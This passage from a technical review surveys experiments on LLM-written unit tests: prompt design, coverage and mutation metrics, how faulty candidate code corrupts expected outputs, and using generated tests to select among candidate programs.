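Planning also changed which inputs the tests used. GPT-5.4 supplied a null value, Java's marker for a missing object, in 33% of the relevant cases with the plain request and in 66% when it planned first. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 31% to 62%. GPT-5.4's use of zero also rose from 56% to 76%, but its use of empty values fell from 49% to 40%. This is the best evidence here that explicit attention to inputs leads a current model to choose less typical ones. But the plan also covered branches and error conditions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking for non-trivial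 inputs.

More unusual inputs did not always mean better checks. Shi and colleagues forced individual conditions in the code to be always true or always false and recorded whether the tests detected the change. GPT-5.4's score on `if` conditions fell from 72% with the plain request to 63% with planning, while the score of Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, rose from 22% to 58%. As Al-Ahmad and colleagues also found, the effect of the prompt depended on the model.

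A user can also switch on a reasoning mode, which makes the model reason without an instruction in the prompt. In the experiment on Python classes, with the longest prompt, this raised the number of GPT-5.2's suites that ran from 46 to 78 out of 100. Claude and Gemini gained 5 to 9 suites, while DeepSeek lost 4. Mutation scores on shared classes changed by less than 1.5 points. For GPT-5.2, switching on reasoning improved reliability more than any choice among the four prompts, and it may make a written analysis phase partly redundant.

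### Examples of other tests

In the older study, by Ouedraogo and colleagues, few-shot prompting with GPT-3.5 reduced the number of test suites that compiled and lowered median coverage. However, they used the same example class throughout, so the example often had little to do with the code under test.

Chudic and Çalıklı compared several ways of choosing the five example tests they put in each prompt. Choosing tests from problems with similar descriptions and code often gave the highest coverage, but random examples from the whole collection came close. They didn't try prompts without examples, so their results can't show whether examples help.

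Their clearest result is that GPT-4o's tests had lower branch coverage (the share of outcomes at decision points that the tests reach) when the examples in the prompt were its own earlier tests of the same class or function. On HumanEval, coverage was 59.4% with these examples and 92.2% with random examples from the whole collection. On ClassEval, the figures were 68.2% and 82.0%. Coverage fell less with human-written examples from the same code and rose slightly with Pynguin's. After repairs, the share of tests that passed was about 1 to 8 points lower with examples from the same code, whatever their source.

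These results bear on the structured prompt, which shows the test writer existing tests for the same problem. The low coverage may not be a fault there, because if the model avoids repeating the tests it has seen, its new tests will cover less by themselves but may still add to the suite. The drop in passing tests is more worrying, because the model may be moving on to cases whose expected outputs are harder to get right. Chudic and Çalıklı did not test an explicit request for different tests, such as the one in the structured prompt.

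### A plain prompt against engineered tools

Researchers have built elaborate systems around test-writing prompts, often to compensate for weak models. Konstantinou and colleagues checked whether four such tools for Java still had an advantage when used with stronger models. HITS splits each method into pieces, SymPrompt prompts the model for a test of each path through the code, TestSpark adds related classes to the prompt, and CoverUp prompts the model for more tests of lines that earlier tests missed. In the plain alternative, the model is told that a class or method has no tests and is asked to write enough to reach 100% coverage. Error messages are then sent back to the model for up to five rounds of repair.

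On six complete Java projects, the tests GPT-4o-mini wrote from the plain prompt had a mutation score of 33.8%, compared with 13.9% to 28.4% for the four tools. The plain prompt also came first overall with Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. These three models, all from 2024, already seem to have made much of the tools' extra engineering unnecessary.

These scores are far below the roughly 90% that Al-Ahmad and colleagues report, mainly because Konstantinou and colleagues measured whole projects, including code that no working test reached. Even after the repair rounds, about 80% of the tests from the plain prompt compiled and fewer than 60% passed. Compiled tests probably failed mainly because their expected outputs were wrong, although many tests also mishandled stand-ins for outside services.

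Two versions of the plain prompt both showed the whole class, but one asked for tests of everything at once and the other asked for tests of a single method at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, asking method by method produced 12,158 tests instead of 3,232 and raised the mutation score from 22.1% to 33.8%, but it took nearly eight times as many requests.

In the Java experiment, unlike the Python one, more tests came with a better score. This is probably because the single request left much of the Java code untested, so additional tests could reach new code, while the Python suites that ran already reached nearly every line. A higher quota should therefore help most when the first few tests leave large parts of the required behaviour unchecked. A short programming problem like the running example has much less room for this gain, though the tests can still miss an edge case.

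The repair rounds suit finished software. When the candidate code may be wrong, the model might change a valid test during these rounds to match faulty code, which is also a risk in TDD-Agent.

### Whether coverage and mutation score predict real bugs

Most of these experiments judge prompts by coverage or mutation score, so their value depends on whether those measures reflect how well the tests detect real bugs. Zhao and colleagues found that both measures help to compare models that are shown correct code, but not models that are shown the buggy code. With correct code, the average branch coverage and the mutation score of a model's tests each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of real bugs the tests detected, but this result is based on only 13 model settings.

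The relationship nearly disappeared within a single model. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 methods at random, along with one model's tests for them, and compared the samples. Tests in samples with higher coverage detected hardly any more bugs, with correlations typically below 0.2, and mutation score also predicted bug detection poorly. The number of tests didn't explain the pattern, since it was only weakly related to bug detection, and limiting every suite to ten tests barely changed the strongest correlations across models.

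Prompt comparisons usually hold the model fixed, so the weak result within a model is a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between prompts. This evidence is indirect, because the random draws contained different methods but used the same prompt.

Mutation scores can also overstate how well tests check code. Shi and colleagues compared a standard Java mutation tool, PIT, with their own targeted changes. By PIT's measure, the tests checked 93% of `if` conditions, but the score was only 45% when full credit required tests to detect both a condition stuck at true and one stuck at false. For error-handling code, the score fell from 45% to 10%. PIT also created mutants for only 1.4% of statements that deliberately raise an error, so tests could score high without testing those statements.

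Another problem is that a mutant can make a program crash. A test that calls the program without checking the answer will then fail, and an ordinary mutation score counts this as a detected fault. Shi and colleagues did not count such accidental detections. Their stricter scores are better at locating gaps in a test suite, but they are also based on artificial changes to code assumed to be correct.

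Neither experiment can show whether the prompt with the highest mutation score also catches the most real bugs, because Zhao and colleagues used real faults with only one prompt, and Al-Ahmad and colleagues compared four prompts using only artificial faults.

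## Experiments that show the test writer existing code

Most of the prompts in the previous section showed the test writer finished code that the researchers assumed was correct. The structured and contrastive prompts show it candidate solutions, which may be wrong, and the test writer can copy their mistakes into the tests.

### How a wrong answer moves from the code into a test

Suppose the structured prompt contains the faulty candidate `sorted(xs)[-2]`, and the test writer decides to try a list with a repeated maximum, [5,5,3]. It can get the expected output from the problem description, which asks for distinct values, and arrive at 3. It can also follow the code. Sorting gives [3,5,5], and the next-to-last element is 5. Following the code requires no interpretation, and it gives a definite answer even where the description is vague. A test writer that does this might produce the following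 tests:

```python
def test_repeated_maximum(self):
    self.assertEqual(second_largest([5, 5, 3]), 5)

def test_single_value(self):
    with self.assertRaises(IndexError):
        second_largest([7])
```

The faulty candidate passes both tests, which every correct program fails. The second test requires the program to crash, though it looks like the careful error handling that the structured prompt calls for.

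When a model bases its tests on faulty code, it often writes tests that pass only if the code crashes. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python libraries. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that at least one model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. It had up to six attempts to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed on the faulty code.

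| Behaviour of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault passed only if the program raised an error. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so the default call crashed, and the generated test passed only if it did. When the researchers carried the faults and tests forward through later changes to the libraries, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end.

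The set-up partly explains why there were more enforcing tests than revealing ones. The model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or the attempts ran out, so a revealing test was kept only when the attempts ran out. An ordinary tool would have discarded that test too. The model also had little information besides the code about what the program should do.

### Tests written from the description, the code or both

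Konstantinou and colleagues, in their study of tests written after code, gave the models a problem description as well. They had five models write ten solutions to each problem in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, three sets of Python problems, and chose the faulty programs as follows:

1. Run each program on the benchmark's tests and keep it if it gives a wrong output.
2. Discard programs that crash.
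3. Discard programs that fail more than half of the tests, because their faults are too easy to find.
4. For each problem, keep the program that fails the fewest tests.

The five models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each wrote tests in a fresh session from the description alone, the faulty code alone, or both. The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they couldn't change a test after the faulty program failed it.

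Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The researchers also tried three ways of making the model reason more while the code was visible. The model either summarised the code before testing it, reasoned about the expected behaviour first (chain-of-thought), or wrote tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them (chain-of-verification). The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each approach lost compared with the description alone.

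| Model | Description and code | Summary | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Code earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
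| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

Konstantinou and colleagues write these differences with a percent sign, but they must be percentage points, because a relative drop of 13% would only lower 25% to about 22%. In relative terms, the tests written after faulty code caught over 40% fewer faults. The table's averages are calculated from the figures for each model. The paper's own averages for chain-of-thought and for code earlier in the conversation are each a point lower, apparently by mistake.

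A summary doesn't help because an accurate summary of buggy code presents the bug as the intended behaviour. For example, an accurate summary of `sorted(xs)[-2]` is "sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element". With chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku wrote more tests (7,789 instead of 4,374) but detected fewer faults. Line coverage doesn't explain the gap, since it was about 95% or higher with every approach except showing the code alone.

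Tests written from both the description and the code detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. On MBPP, even tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions alone did better than tests written from the original description and the code, by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

In the last column of the table, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and the user then asked for tests. A pipeline that uses one conversation to write both the code and the tests therefore shows the test writer the code, even if the test-writing prompt leaves it out.

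#### Better inputs, worse expected outputs

A test needs only the right input to trigger a fault, but it also needs the right expected output to detect one. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. Seeing the code therefore seems to help a model find inputs that trigger faults, but also to make it more likely to get the expected outputs wrong. This is an inference from the two rates, because they did not check the expected outputs directly.

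Their detection rates don't measure how often the tests reject correct code. The 25% is low partly by design, because the programs were subtly wrong and came from the same models that wrote the tests. A model that misread a problem when writing the program may well misread it again when writing the tests.

### Correct code against faulty code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, counted invalid tests. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4 and several with 7 or 8 billion parameters, five prompts for 470 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The faulty programs were the models' own failed solutions. The figures below are averages of the published results across the three benchmarks.

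| What the prompt shows | Valid tests | Suites with only valid tests | Bugs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72.4% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 44.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 27.4% | 38.1% |
| Correct code | 62.3% | 34.1% | 35.5% |
| Faulty code | 47.0% | 27.5% | 23.3% |

The abstract reports that showing the test writer correct code instead of faulty code improved test accuracy by 57% and bug detection by 24%. These are relative gains, equal to 26.8 and 9.3 percentage points. Llama 3 has identical results for the two prompts with faulty code in every table, which looks like a copying error, but leaving that model out would raise the 47.1% test accuracy with faulty code by only about two points.

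A pipeline that checks generated code can't show the test writer only correct programs, because it has not yet determined which ones are correct. The useful comparison is therefore between the description alone and the description with faulty code. Adding the faulty code cut the share of valid tests by 25 percentage points and the share of fully valid suites from 48% to 27%. At τ = 1, correct programs pass only the fully valid suites.

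Bug detection fell by 2.5 points, much less than in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. This is probably because Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, so many had obvious faults that almost any valid test would catch. The detection rate can be misleading by itself. On APPS, GPT-4-turbo's tests detected 63.4% of the bugs whether or not it saw the faulty code, but seeing the code reduced its share of valid tests from 68.4% to 50.5%. The faulty code therefore caused more false rejections without causing more false acceptances of the bugs in the sample.

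Copying can't account for all the invalid tests. When the models saw only the faulty code, 53% of their tests were invalid, but the faulty program passed only 34.8% of all their tests. At least 18% of the tests therefore failed on both the correct and the faulty program. Perhaps the models detected a fault and guessed, or made mistakes while tracing unfamiliar code. These models are old, and newer ones probably trace code more reliably, so they could copy its behavior more exactly.

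Having a different model write the tests does little to stop faulty code from making them less accurate. Showing the test writer faulty code instead of correct code lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points when the model had written the code itself and by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues also used 41 real bugs from GitHub projects, without descriptions. When only suites with no invalid tests counted, the models detected 13.5% of the bugs when shown the corrected code and 7.1% when shown the faulty code. When every valid test counted, the gap was smaller, 35.3% against 31.0%. The researchers had selected these bugs from nearly a thousand because the models wrote some valid tests for them, so the absolute rates overstate how many bugs the models would detect in real projects.

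### Hiding the code when the model predicts the output

If seeing the code helps a model choose inputs but harms the expected outputs it writes, a pipeline could show the code only while the model chooses inputs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, tried a form of this with the same five models. They collected 6,066 faulty programs, each exposed by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. They then selected suites from a pool of model-written tests to match the full pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. These suites triggered 32–39% of the faults but detected only 1–2%.

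Next, they took the tests that triggered a fault, removed the expected outputs, and asked the model to work out those outputs from the description. In the running example, the model would see the call `second_largest([5, 5, 3])` and a description containing the word "distinct", but no program to trace.

For suites chosen by mutation score, new expected outputs written without the code raised average fault detection from 1.8% to 8.5% across the models and benchmarks. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1.0% to 28.6%. Those suites triggered 77% of the faults, so the new expected outputs still caught fewer than four in ten of the triggered faults. Without the code, the model still has the harder task of working out the right answer, on problems that models had already got wrong.

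The gain may not be reliable. Detection did not change at all for suites chosen by line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because only the expected outputs had changed. That explanation is hard to accept, because those suites also triggered about a third of the faults, and better expected outputs should have caught some of them. They also used the reference solution to find the triggering tests, but a working pipeline would not have one and would have to rewrite the expected output of every test.

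The starting rate of 1–2% is far below the 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues measured for tests written after faulty code. Harder faults are one reason. Another may be the repair step. Hamidi and colleagues ran the test generator with its default settings, while Konstantinou and colleagues had changed it to repair only compilation errors. If the generator also sends failing tests back to the model, the model may change a correct expected output to match the bug.

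Evidence from real software is limited but supports the same conclusion. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) covers ten bugs in a Java library. The researchers turned each bug fix into a plain-language requirement, and five models wrote code for the expected result without seeing the program. Their code agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour. These conditions were favourable because a requirement written from the fix describes the behaviour that the bug broke.

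Removing all context from the prompt goes too far, because the model has to be shown how to call the function. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026), models that saw only the opening lines of a test had to guess at methods, arguments and expected outputs, and some of their code didn't compile. The pipeline can show how to call the function by including its header, `def second_largest(xs):`, without the body.

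### What code can add

Showing the test writer the body can still help. A candidate might use one method for lists of up to 1,000 values and another for longer lists. Nothing in the problem description would lead a test writer to try 1,001 values, but the code makes that boundary obvious. In the table from Huang and colleagues, adding correct code to the description raised bug detection from 40.6% to 47.4%.

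Code that is known to be faulty gives the test writer something specific to aim at. As the audits of expected outputs showed, larger models found about twice as many revealing inputs when they saw a faulty program and had to break it. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, built a system around this idea called AdverTest, which works in a loop:

1. One model writes tests for a program, and another writes faulty versions of it, each with a single changed line.
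2. The system runs the tests on every faulty version.
3. For each version that the tests miss, the test writer sees the original line and the changed line. It writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the changed version.
4. The other model writes new faults where the tests look weak, and the loop starts again.

With DeepSeek V3.2, AdverTest detected 66.63% of 200 real Java bugs. HITS, the best of the other model-based tools in the comparison, detected 61.38%, and the older generator EvoSuite detected 44.36%. Chang and colleagues report the 5.25-point gap between AdverTest and HITS as a relative improvement of 8.56%. They also removed or replaced parts of AdverTest in a smaller test on 50 bugs, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

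| Version of AdverTest | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54% |
| A rule-based tool writes the faults | 46% |
| The test writer learns that faults survived, but not which | 40% |
| The test writer sees only which lines its tests missed | 34% |
| One round of tests, with no feedback | 26% |

Each bug is worth two points here, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Still, a concrete fault seems to be a better guide than a list of untested lines. One bug in a chart-drawing library appeared only when the left-hand block was wider than its container, so that the space left for the right-hand block was negative. Of the five tools, only AdverTest found it, after its fault writer changed `Math.max` to `Math.min` and the existing tests still passed.

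These results don't carry over to candidate code that may be wrong, because Chang and colleagues generated every test, including those of the competing tools, from the fixed version of the program. They used the buggy version only to score the tests. In the chart example, the call to `Math.max` was part of the fix. They acknowledge that a tool given the buggy version would treat the buggy behaviour as expected.

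Two lines from the running example show how much depends on which version counts as correct:

```python
v = sorted(set(xs))
v = sorted(xs)
```

If the original program contains the first line and the planted fault is the second, a test writer asked to tell the two versions apart can use the input [5,5,3] and expect 3. If the original program already has the bug, it contains the second line, and the planted "fault" is the addition of `set`. The same request then produces a test that expects 5 for [5,5,3].

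### Code presented as correct, as unknown or as faulty

The experiments thus differ in what they tell the test writer about the code, as well as in whether the code is right.

| How the test writer meets the code | Where | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | Charoosaei and colleagues; the original program in AdverTest | Sound expected outputs if the code is correct, copied bugs if it isn't |
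| With unknown status | Konstantinou and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Models rely on the code anyway, and faulty code spoils many expected outputs |
| As faulty | The planted faults in AdverTest | More revealing inputs, but the right output must come from the description or a correct program |

In a pipeline that checks generated code, no one knows whether a candidate is correct, whatever the prompt implies. The structured prompt by Gureja and colleagues comes closest to presenting the candidate as correct, since it describes it as "a code solution" without mentioning that it may be wrong.

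The contrastive prompt mixes two conditions. The word "candidate" suggests that the programs may or may not be correct, but requiring each one to fail a test treats them all as faulty. This requirement is probably an improvement over the structured prompt when a program is faulty, because a test that copies the program's output can't make it fail. But it pushes the test writer towards the invalid tests described earlier when the program is correct.

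Showing the test writer several candidates instead of one lets it compare their outputs. If one program returns 5 for [5,5,3] and another returns 3, the input is worth testing, and the test writer has a reason to check the description for the right answer. This fails when all the candidates misread the description in the same way, and it requires the model to trace each program accurately without running it. A pipeline could avoid the tracing by running the candidates and listing the inputs on which they disagree.

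None of these experiments shows the same program under all three labels, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. The gains from training on data filtered with structured and contrastive suites suggest only that the prompts' other changes helped more than the copied bugs hurt. Telling the model that the code may be wrong and that expected outputs must come from the description might help. But chain-of-thought and self-checking were also instructions to be more careful, and they didn't close the gap while the model could see the faulty code. There is better evidence for keeping the code out of the step that predicts the output.

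## Experiments that use the tests to choose among candidate programs

When tests only rank programs, an invalid test costs a correct program one point and doesn't eliminate it. Researchers study this use with a simple procedure:

1. A model writes many candidate solutions to a problem.
2. A test writer, which may be the same model, writes tests for that problem.
3. A program runs every candidate on every test and picks the candidate that passes the most.
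4. The benchmark's hidden tests decide whether that candidate is correct.

Selected accuracy is the share of problems for which the chosen candidate is correct. Two useful comparisons are the accuracy of a randomly chosen candidate and the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. The second is an upper limit on selected accuracy, because no choice can succeed if every candidate is wrong.

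### From one test to a hundred

Ma and colleagues collected 200 programs and 100 tests for each problem in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests. They drew smaller samples from these to see how accuracy depended on the number of programs and tests. More tests improved accuracy with every combination of models they tried. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was about 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 for programs by the stronger Llama3-70B.

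A large number of tests can also make up for a model that is weaker at writing tests. Gemma-2-27B did much worse than Llama3.1-70B when each wrote one test per problem, but about as well when each wrote 100. Ma and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tests were more varied.

Extra tests helped most on hard problems. Ma and colleagues removed problems without any correct candidate and sorted the rest into five groups by the share of candidates that were correct. Easy problems have little room for improvement, since even a random pick is usually right. They also built a system that gives harder problems more tests, but with the same amount of computation it gained at most about half a point.

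Generating more programs didn't always help, and with one combination of models, the accuracy of the selected programs fell as the number of candidates grew. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which large samples included wrong answers that misled the checker. This fits the calculation about lucky candidates.

Their test-writing prompt names *unittest* and asks for a test class, as the minimal prompt does for Python. Unlike the minimal prompt, it shows a candidate solution and sets no quota of tests or non-trivial inputs. It also tells the test writer that it doesn't need to test whether the function raises exceptions, which should prevent many of the made-up requirements that the structured prompt encourages. They didn't compare this prompt with others, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

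If the prompt for writing tests includes a candidate program, someone must choose which candidate to include. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a method that writes the same number of tests for each candidate, pools the tests, and scores every candidate on the whole pool. A test that copies one candidate's bug then has little weight in the scores, unless many candidates share the bug.

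### Training a small test writer

Writing 100 tests per problem with a large model is expensive, so Ma and colleagues trained a small one, CodeRM-8B, in four steps:

1. They took programming problems with known solutions and removed those that are hard to test, such as problems involving randomness.
2. Llama3.1-70B wrote tests for each problem. When a test failed on the known solution, the model saw the result and corrected the expected output.
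3. A weaker model wrote wrong solutions, and the researchers discarded tests that failed to reject them.
4. They trained Llama3.1-8B to write the remaining tests when given the problem and its solution.

The third training step raised the accuracy of the selected programs on MBPP Plus, another set of Python problems with extra hidden tests. Accuracy was 63.27% with the untrained model's tests, 64.96% after training without this step, and 66.31% after training with it.

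The next table shows the main results with 100 candidates per problem. CodeT also groups the candidates by the tests they pass. Llama3.1-70B wrote the tests that CodeT used here.

| Benchmark | Model that wrote the programs | Random candidate | CodeT | Most CodeRM-8B tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | Llama3-8B | 53.58% | 65.30% | 72.01% |
| HumanEval Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 82.96% | 85.30% | 86.38% |
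| MBPP Plus | Llama3-8B | 49.20% | 59.20% | 66.71% |
| MBPP Plus | GPT-4o-mini | 71.59% | 73.40% | 75.20% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama3-8B | 11.98% | 12.61% | 15.21% |

CodeRM-8B's tests were about as useful as those of Llama3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. With the larger model's tests, Llama3-8B reached 72.04% on HumanEval Plus. Both models' tests improved Llama3-8B's score much less on LiveCodeBench, which has harder and more recent problems. But GPT-4o-mini gained up to 4.37 points there, more than on HumanEval Plus.

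Simple counting and CodeT used different tests in the table, which may explain why counting seems to do better. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared the two methods on the same programs and tests. On MBPP+ (also written MBPP Plus), CodeT did better by 6.1 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, its advantage was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The two methods did not differ clearly on HumanEval+, and counting sometimes did better on LiveCodeBench.

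### The same tests as a filter

Tests that are good enough for ranking programs can be very poor at accepting or rejecting a single one. Ma and colleagues also measured how well CodeRM-8B's tests, each of which is a small suite of cases, classify individual programs. The rates below are calculated from the accuracy, F1 score and "false acceptance rate" they published for HumanEval Plus.

| Rule for accepting a program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
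|---|---|---|
| Passes every case in one suite | 50% | 7% |
| Passes the most suites out of 100 | 79% | 18% |

The published "false acceptance rate" for a single suite is 11.17%, but its formula gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The calculation also implies that 53.6% of all candidates were correct, which matches the 53.58% in the earlier table.

A filter that used one of these suites at τ = 1 would therefore reject half of the correct programs, yet using a hundred such suites together raised the accuracy of the selected programs from 54% to 72%. Filtering often relies on only one suite per problem, so an improvement in selection is weak evidence that a prompt produces suites fit for filtering.

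The second row also depends on the other candidates. A program that passes the most suites in one group might not do so in another. When all the candidates are wrong, the procedure still returns one of them. Invalid tests that every candidate fails don't affect the ranking. Selected accuracy doesn't show any of these problems, so a developer can't use it to judge how far to trust a single program that has passed its tests.

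### Where newer models lose correct programs

The models in Ma and colleagues' main results are from 2024 or earlier. Menet and colleagues tried selection with three newer open models. Each model wrote ten programs and ten test suites per problem. The results below are for Qwen3-235B, with programs ranked by the average share of tests they passed.

| Benchmark | Random candidate | Selected | At least one correct |
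|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard | 27.4% | 35.4% | 46.4% |
| Quantum programming | 52.7% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| LeetCode | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.6% |

Selection recovered about two thirds of the possible gain on the last two benchmarks, and somewhat less than half on BigCodeBenchHard. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on BigCodeBenchHard only from 37.2% to 38.2%. A random program by GPT-OSS was more likely to be correct than one by Qwen3 on that benchmark, but Menet and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote much worse test suites. A model's skill at writing code is therefore a poor guide to its skill at writing tests. No comparable experiment is known for the strongest models of late 2026.

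Selection can also be slow, because every program has to run on every test suite. Doubling the number of both programs and suites quadruples the number of runs. Over five repetitions of the experiment on one of the quantum-programming benchmarks, which has 143 problems, running the tests took 21.5 hours, while writing all the code and tests took 12.7 hours.

Galanti and colleagues separated three reasons why selection fails:

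- There may be no correct candidate.
- A correct and a wrong candidate may pass exactly the same tests, so the results can't tell them apart.
- The results may separate the two, but the selection rule picks the wrong one.

To measure the effect of the second reason, they calculated how well a perfect selector could do given only which tests each candidate passed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older model, with 500 candidates per problem.

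| Benchmark | Selected by CodeT | Best possible from the test results | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% | 42.9% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% | 80.3% |

On BigCodeBench, the largest loss came from tests that didn't separate correct programs from wrong ones. Galanti and colleagues think this happens mainly because the tests leave out behaviour on which the programs differ. Wrong expected outputs may add to the loss, because two programs that return different values both fail a test that expects a third value. On LiveCodeBench, the main obstacle was the code, since 57% of problems had no correct candidate even after 500 attempts.

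With 50 candidates, selected accuracy was already within two points of the figures for 500. When a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, wrote the tests for the same candidates, selected accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. This suggests that changing the prompt to elicit different inputs could help more than using a larger model, though Galanti and colleagues did not vary the prompt.

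Better tests would improve selection. When the researchers used tests written by a compressed version of the same 7B model to choose among 50 of its candidates, accuracy on BigCodeBench rose to 53.5%, from 46.3% for a single answer. When they instead selected with some of the benchmark's tests and kept the rest hidden, accuracy reached 67.9%.

Instead of tests, *CodeScaler* (2026) used a reward model, which reads each program and scores it without running any code. With eight candidates per problem, this worked about as well as running eight generated tests.

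### A false sentence in the problem description

Some pipelines hide the candidate programs from the test writer so it can't copy their bugs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) does this for programs that control industrial machines. The model writes the tests first, in a separate context, and doesn't see them while writing the code. Both contexts contain the same description, however, so the model can misunderstand it the same way when writing the code and the tests.

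He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such misunderstandings deliberately in *Verification Trap*. They added one false sentence to each problem and left the hidden tests unchanged. In HumanEval+ and MBPP problems, the sentence said that the input sequence was already sorted, and in LiveCodeBench problems, it said that all inputs were small. A model then wrote 64 candidate programs per problem from the altered description, and the test writer received the same description.

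In the running example, the false guarantee might lead a model to write this program:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    for x in reversed(xs):
        if x != xs[-1]:
            return x
    return None
```

One candidate program for finding the second-largest distinct value in a list starts at the end and returns the first value that differs from the last one. It correctly returns 3 for [3,5,5], but returns 1 instead of 2 for [3,1,2]. If every test uses a sorted list, this program gets the same score as a correct one. He et al. break such ties by choosing the candidate that the model wrote first.

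Selected accuracy fell in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.35 to 13.81 points. The next table shows four of them, with the figure for the original description first. The last column is the share of problems where a correct candidate existed but the tests led to a wrong one being chosen.

| Benchmark and model | Selected | At least one correct | Correct candidate missed |
|---|---|---|---|
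| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.81% → 72.00% | 90.54% → 84.00% | 4.73% → 12.00% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | 86.67% → 73.33% | 95.33% → 86.67% | 8.67% → 13.33% |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.60% → 64.67% | 83.56% → 84.00% | 10.96% → 19.33% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 86.39% → 80.27% | 91.16% → 88.44% | 4.76% → 8.16% |

The false sentence leaves some problems without a correct candidate and causes worse picks on others. Across all eleven combinations, each effect accounts for about half of the average drop of 8.43 points. In the MBPP row, worse picks account for the whole drop.

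#### How the sentence changed the tests

He and colleagues measured the share of tests whose input list was unsorted and so contradicted the false guarantee. On HumanEval+, this share fell from 43.6% to 33.9% with the 7B Qwen model, 42.8% to 29.8% with the 14B model, and 40.6% to 21.8% with the 32B model. A true but irrelevant sentence in the same place hardly changed the share.

Part of what He and colleagues describe as a blind spot is correct behaviour. If the description says the input is sorted, it is reasonable to leave out unsorted lists, since tests with forbidden inputs are normally invalid. The experiment is best understood as a study of wrong specifications, because its hidden tests follow the original problem and so fail programs that do what the altered description allows.

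Some of the failures can't be excused this way. On one HumanEval problem, the chosen program assumed that every number after the first even number in a list was also even. The false guarantee doesn't imply this, since [2,3] is sorted but 3 is odd. A correct program was among the 64 candidates, but no test used an input that exposed the mistake.

To isolate the effect on the tests, the researchers kept the candidates generated from the false description and removed the sentence only from the test writer's prompt. On HumanEval+, the share of problems where a correct candidate was available but not selected fell by 2.86 percentage points with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the test writer, 4.29 with GPT-4o-mini and 7.86 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Because the candidates stayed the same, selected accuracy must have risen by the same amounts.

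#### A normal and a sceptical prompt

The normal test-writing prompt specifies a fixed number of assertions with diverse inputs that "stay within the input constraints stated in the prompt". The minimal, structured and contrastive prompts lack this clause. The clause should prevent many invalid tests when the description is correct, but it also instructs the test writer to respect any false guarantee about inputs in the description.

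He and colleagues also wrote a sceptical prompt, in which they asked for tests that show whether candidates rely too heavily on assumptions in the description, for example about order, repeated values, sign or range. They told the test writer to include unordered lists, duplicates and boundary cases, while respecting the types of the inputs. In the running example, this prompt would probably produce a test with [3,1,2] despite the false guarantee.

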